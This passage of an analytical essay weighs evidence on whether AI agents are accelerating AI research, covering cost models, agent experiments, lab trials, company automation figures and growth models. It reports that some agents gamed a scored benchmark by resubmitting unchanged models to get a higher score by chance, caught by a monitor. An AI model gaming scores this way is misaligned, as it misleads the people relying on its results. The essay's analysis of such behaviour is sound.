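In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is impressive but narrow, because Sonnet 5 optimised for the ten behaviours the audit measured, while Anthropic's full training has to cover much more.

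### How fast the price is falling

Where agents are still too expensive, the wait depends on how fast their price falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates the price of AI models at constant quality from 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The whole fall happened in 2025 and came from new models that offered more for a similar price.

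A laboratory pays for finished tasks, though, and a model with cheap tokens may use more of them per task. Zhu's November revision withdraws an earlier result on the price per completed task, because the data can't show whether that price rose or fell. The figures for each model's token use come from a single measurement in summer 2026, applied to all earlier months.

Zhu also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. That estimate follows the cheapest model able to do a job, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. A laboratory would want to buy the cheapest able model, so Epoch AI's figure, if accurate, is closer to the right measure. With constant wages, a machine that is a hundred times too expensive reaches the threshold in less than two years at Epoch AI's rate and in nine years at Zhu's rate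 for tokens.

### Paying for failures and checks

An agent with a 50% success rate can be far cheaper per hour than a person and still fail the cost test. Let a be the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking the result, p the chance of success and H the cost of having a person do the task. If the agent fails, the person does the task after all, and the expected cost is a + v + (1−p)H. The agent is worth using when this is less than H, which simplifies to

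a + v < pH

The rule is the same if the laboratory keeps retrying until an attempt succeeds, as long as each attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. At 50% reliability, an attempt and its check together must cost less than half as much as the person.

At the rates Chen and colleagues paid, a ten-hour task, close to Sol's 11.3-hour horizon, costs $1,500 for a person and $40 for an agent, assuming the agent also takes ten hours. The table shows the longest check still worth paying for. In the last column, the checker is assumed to miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure is assumed to do an extra $5,000 of damage, for example by sending later experiments in the wrong direction.

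| Success rate | Agent at $4 an hour | Free agent | $4 an hour, some failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 hours | 2 hours | Never worthwhile |
| 50% | 4.7 hours | 5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 80% | 7.7 hours | 8 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 95% | 9.2 hours | 9.5 hours | 9.1 hours |

Making the agent free allows only 16 more minutes of checking, while raising its success rate from 50% to 80% allows three more hours. For tasks like this one, further price cuts will therefore matter much less than reliability and the cost of checking.

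Higher reliability currently means much shorter tasks. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and about one hour at 80%. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models somewhat. Splitting a ten-hour task into ten one-hour steps doesn't solve the problem, because all ten would succeed only 11% of the time. Someone would have to check the work along the way, which would raise v.

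In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a program did the checking, so v was close to zero and the agents could fail dozens of times with little loss. Checking still had problems, and a monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Agents without a score to improve

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, research tasks that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model fees and more money for computing. The original authors then graded its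 paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

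Poor judgement caused most of the agents' problems. They began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' early ideas, but discarded them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers, including a copy of the agent's own model, pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

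A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software had similar problems, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. It did find a real-world dataset to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

Two questions and three main runs are a very small sample. If one of these papers represents three months of work by one researcher at $150 an hour, it would cost about $72,000. Under the cost rule, an agent's attempt at $3,000 plus two days of expert review at $2,400 would then be worth paying for if it succeeded 7.5% of the time. Three failures can't rule that out, since they are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Stronger evidence of a low success rate is how far the papers were from acceptance and how consistently the agents made the same mistakes. If those mistakes are built into the model, most further attempts would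 be rejected too.

The grading has weaknesses too. The researchers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and they disclose this. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. But they released most of the material, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted had largely found the same faults as the researchers did.

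### What short, scored tasks cannot show

Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded using the same model that failed for Kirgis and colleagues. The most obvious difference is that Chen's agents received a reliable score after each short experiment. Someone had already decided what to measure, built the tests and made sure that a higher score meant better behaviour. A scored task can't show whether an agent could do that work, or whether it would notice that a question was badly posed.

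When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. New or rare problems have no benchmark, and Chen and colleagues see this as one of the main obstacles to automating their field.

Short tasks also don't show how much slow feedback would limit an agent. An agent that learns the result after 30 minutes can try hundreds of ideas in a week. If each experiment took three days, the same agent would get two or three results, and choosing the right experiment would matter far more than working quickly. Some failures in AI behaviour may appear only after days of autonomous work, so even well-defined problems can take a long time to test.

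How much this holds back AI research overall depends on how much of the work is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows. If scored work makes up half of all research tasks and σ is 0.5, unlimited agents for that half would raise research effort at most fourfold. If it makes up 80%, the limit is 25-fold. AI companies may be able to turn more of their research into scored work, which would raise the limit even if the agents' judgement did not improve.

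### At the laboratory bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial that came close to having AI direct people's laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks, including growing human cells and assembling DNA. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

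The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. But so few people finished that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time.

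The partial results lean in AI's favour. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just misses statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If each attempt costs the same, a factor of 1.4 would cut the cost per completed task by about 30%, more than enough to pay for a chatbot subscription. At the low end of the interval, the cost would rise by about 35%.

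The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA work, and beginners were unlikely to notice. An experienced technician would catch more of these errors but would also need less advice. Newer models may make fewer of them, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems released since the trial that handle sequences better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

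## Records from organisations that already use AI in research

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures in 2026 on how they use AI in their own research. The figures cover AI's share of the work and each researcher's output, neither of which measures the speed of technical progress. AI's share has risen greatly within a year. Output per researcher has risen several-fold by some measures and much less by others. The best models have kept improving at roughly the same rate as in 2025.

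### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that reached production and that its records attribute to Claude. The records miss some of Claude's lines, and other programs generated some of the remainder, so people typed less than 20%. But line counts are a poor guide to who did the work, because they leave out tasks such as deciding what to build, which might take an engineer a morning before Claude writes a thousand lines.

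In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype index of how far Claude has automated the company's research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involved). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI does large parts of a task under close direction at AL3. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

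Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that its own models made the ratings. A model might well overrate the work of another copy of itself. If the same model rated every month in the same way, this bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access to data comparable to what its employees have. These evaluators may eventually be able to check the ratings by rating a sample of the same work by hand.

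OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, up to tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI set this definition and did the measuring itself. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. So the system still needs a supervisor for tasks much shorter than several days. Human interns also need supervision, but the cost of the system should include the supervisor's time.

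OpenAI also measures how long its agents work. By mid-August, its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Until June, total agent time had been lower than human time. Time an agent spends on a wrong idea counts as much as time that leads to a finding, so agents didn't necessarily do three quarters of the research.

Spending is a somewhat better guide. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. At $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first developer trial, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. The median researcher's agents would then cost about half as much as the researcher, and a heavy user's nearly six times as much. OpenAI probably pays less than this to run the agents, and its definition of "researcher" includes managers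 and infrastructure staff.

### How much more each researcher produces

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tries to estimate how much extra research the eightfold figure could represent.

He starts with a researcher who splits the day between coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1, total output rises by a factor of

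U = M^b

where M is the increase in code and b is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold. The result barely changes for other elasticities, because the eightfold figure already reflects how people have rearranged their time. It does depend on b, which Kwa sets at 0.5 throughout. At b = 0.3 the gain would be 1.9-fold, and at 0.7 it would be 4.3-fold.

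Some of the new code is also worth less than the old. AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the gain falls to about twofold. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5, though he acknowledges that others at METR disagree.

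Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when engineers write code faster. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and raises the gain per researcher to the power of 0.55 to get the speed-up of research as a whole. By this estimate, a 2.5-fold gain per researcher makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take a 3.5-fold gain.

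This fits Anthropic's reports on its overall progress. In its April system card, the document that accompanies a new model, the company described the acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace. In its September card, it again reported no such doubling. Kwa points out that Anthropic's method for this judgement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the true speedup is 1.2 or 1.9 times.

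Anthropic's staff give a higher estimate of their own output. In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of the company's February risk report, notes that well-calibrated answers to surveys like this are hard to get. METR also objects that the report's argument overlooks the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

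Gains look smaller the closer one measures to the finished product. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues (2026) found 2.09 times as many merge requests (proposals to add code to a shared project). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code shrank in the same proportion on its way to finished work, it would become about 1.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range and most software projects are not much like AI research.

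Part of the loss comes from steps that people still do. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as engineers submit more code. Another part comes from useful work that has little to do with research. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, though, and the fixes made the service more reliable without making the next model smarter.

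### How strong the feedback is

For progress to keep accelerating, a better model has to speed up research enough to produce an even larger improvement in the next one. Cunningham and colleagues start from Charles Jones's 1995 model, where the only feedback loop is that new ideas get harder to find as research advances. Their baseline model adds a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and so better at finding the next improvement.

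They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human labour or computing power. That requires

r × e × m > 1

Here r is the returns to research, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and m is the number of points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one. Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put m at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. These values give their 15% threshold for e, which is about 1/6.5. At that gain, one extra point leads to enough additional research to produce another, so the process sustains itself.

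The estimate of the actual gain comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers now produce four times as much, as Anthropic's staff say, the gain averages about 9% per point.

The true average is probably lower, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and measures what people produce, whereas e measures all research effort, including the computing that experiments need. With Kwa's 2.5-fold gain and the same allowance for computing, the average falls to about 3%. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If output doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would be worth 17% each, which is above the threshold.

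The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on an estimate of how fast algorithms have improved. The table shows the results of the same formula for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 15% |
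| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% |

At tenfold a year, even a 9% gain would be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. In a short note on the paper, METR staff who worked on it call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. I think that the loop was probably too weak on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, and that nobody knows how strong it is now.

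The more detailed models show how an acceleration could start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold, and even making it infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Progress therefore speeds up for a while, then slows unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

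AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a program can check whether an algorithm runs faster but not whether a business plan is good. Their final model adds an economic loop in which companies earn more money from better AI and spend it on more chips and data. Individual AI companies already benefit from this loop, so progress can speed up even where better algorithms alone would not be enough.

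### Capability growth in 2026

If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, the best models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's index does not clearly show this. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. At 14 points a year, Astra would have scored about 165. The two-point difference is too small to mean much, since starting from a different model could remove it.

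Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Coding agents can't have caused that change, because Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code in early 2025.

Ordinary growth in computing and algorithms is enough to explain the recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. With a threefold annual gain in algorithms, effective computing grows 12- to 15-fold a year, which corresponds to 16 to 18 points a year at their value for m. The observed pace is slightly lower. This check is rough because data on training since 2024 are scarce, but it leaves no unexplained growth to attribute to research by AI.

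However, AI's contribution might not be visible yet. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. With no allowance for wordy code, his conversion turns these figures into research speeds of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8 times normal. If every leading company had made the same gains and put the improvements into new models immediately, the index would have been only about three points higher by the end of June. A delay of a few months between finding an improvement and releasing a model that uses it would make the difference smaller.

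The slope of a capability index isn't enough to tell whether AI progress is feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, but the early cycles may look no different from before, so the change can go unnoticed for a long time. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, for example because a company's research has become more productive for some other reason.

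### Bottlenecks, or too little machine effort?

Capability growth has stayed steady even though automation has risen quickly. Bottlenecks in the remaining human work or in computing may be offsetting the gains, or machine effort may have been too small or too recent to have much effect so far. In the earlier example, machine effort starts at 1% of human effort and doubles every year, and hardly anyone notices for three years.

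A figure from OpenAI supports the idea that machine effort was very small until recently. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have been below 1% at the start of the year. In Anthropic's index, too, nearly all of the growth in AI-led work came after February. Most models released by September would therefore have had at most a few months of this help.

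There is also good evidence of bottlenecks, most obviously in judgement. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers had. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher was about to take a detour, and Mythos Preview's choice beat the human one 64% of the time, up from 51% for the company's best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both tests.

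Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, its evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people could spend all their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work. The growth models from the earlier sections don't support this. If people keep 5% of the tasks for ever, unlimited machine labour raises research effort at most 20-fold with fixed proportions and 400-fold at σ = 0.5. Either increase would be very large, but growth would not keep accelerating afterwards. At today's level of automation the limit is much lower. If Claude had unlimited speed and needed no supervision on the 26% of work it leads, but gave no help with the rest, research effort could rise at most 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5.

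Computing is the other likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. OpenAI's researchers now run more experiments each than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips has also grown a lot, so the increase doesn't show that agents have eased the bottleneck.

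In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce. The figures don't measure how much those extra experiments were worth.

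Both explanations can be partly right, but they lead to different expectations. If machine effort was too small, progress should speed up as that effort grows. If algorithmic research became 1.8 times faster and stayed that way, it would add five or six points a year to the index, enough to be noticeable after a year or so if computing kept growing at its old pace. If bottlenecks are absorbing the gains, spending on agents could rise another tenfold with little effect on progress.

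The index alone would be a poor test, because it also rises when companies buy more chips. Measuring algorithmic efficiency directly would be better, but that requires knowing how much computing went into each new model, and companies have published little of this information since 2024. They could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on AI labour, so nobody can tell whether agents account for a tenth of research effort or a thousandth.

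*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Kwa's calculation shows how time use could reveal the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other research work. If coding took half the day before AI, and code output has since risen eightfold, researchers should now spend about 50% of their time coding at σ = 1, 17% at σ = 0.5 and 3.5% at σ = 0.3. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the amount of useful code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa thinks a share below 17% is unlikely, which would rule out strong bottlenecks between coding and other research work, unless people are writing a lot of code they don't need.

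The most direct test would be for a company to randomly assign some teams more AI labour and others more computing for experiments, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers would achieve little unless computing also doubled, adding AI agents alone is unlikely to help much either.
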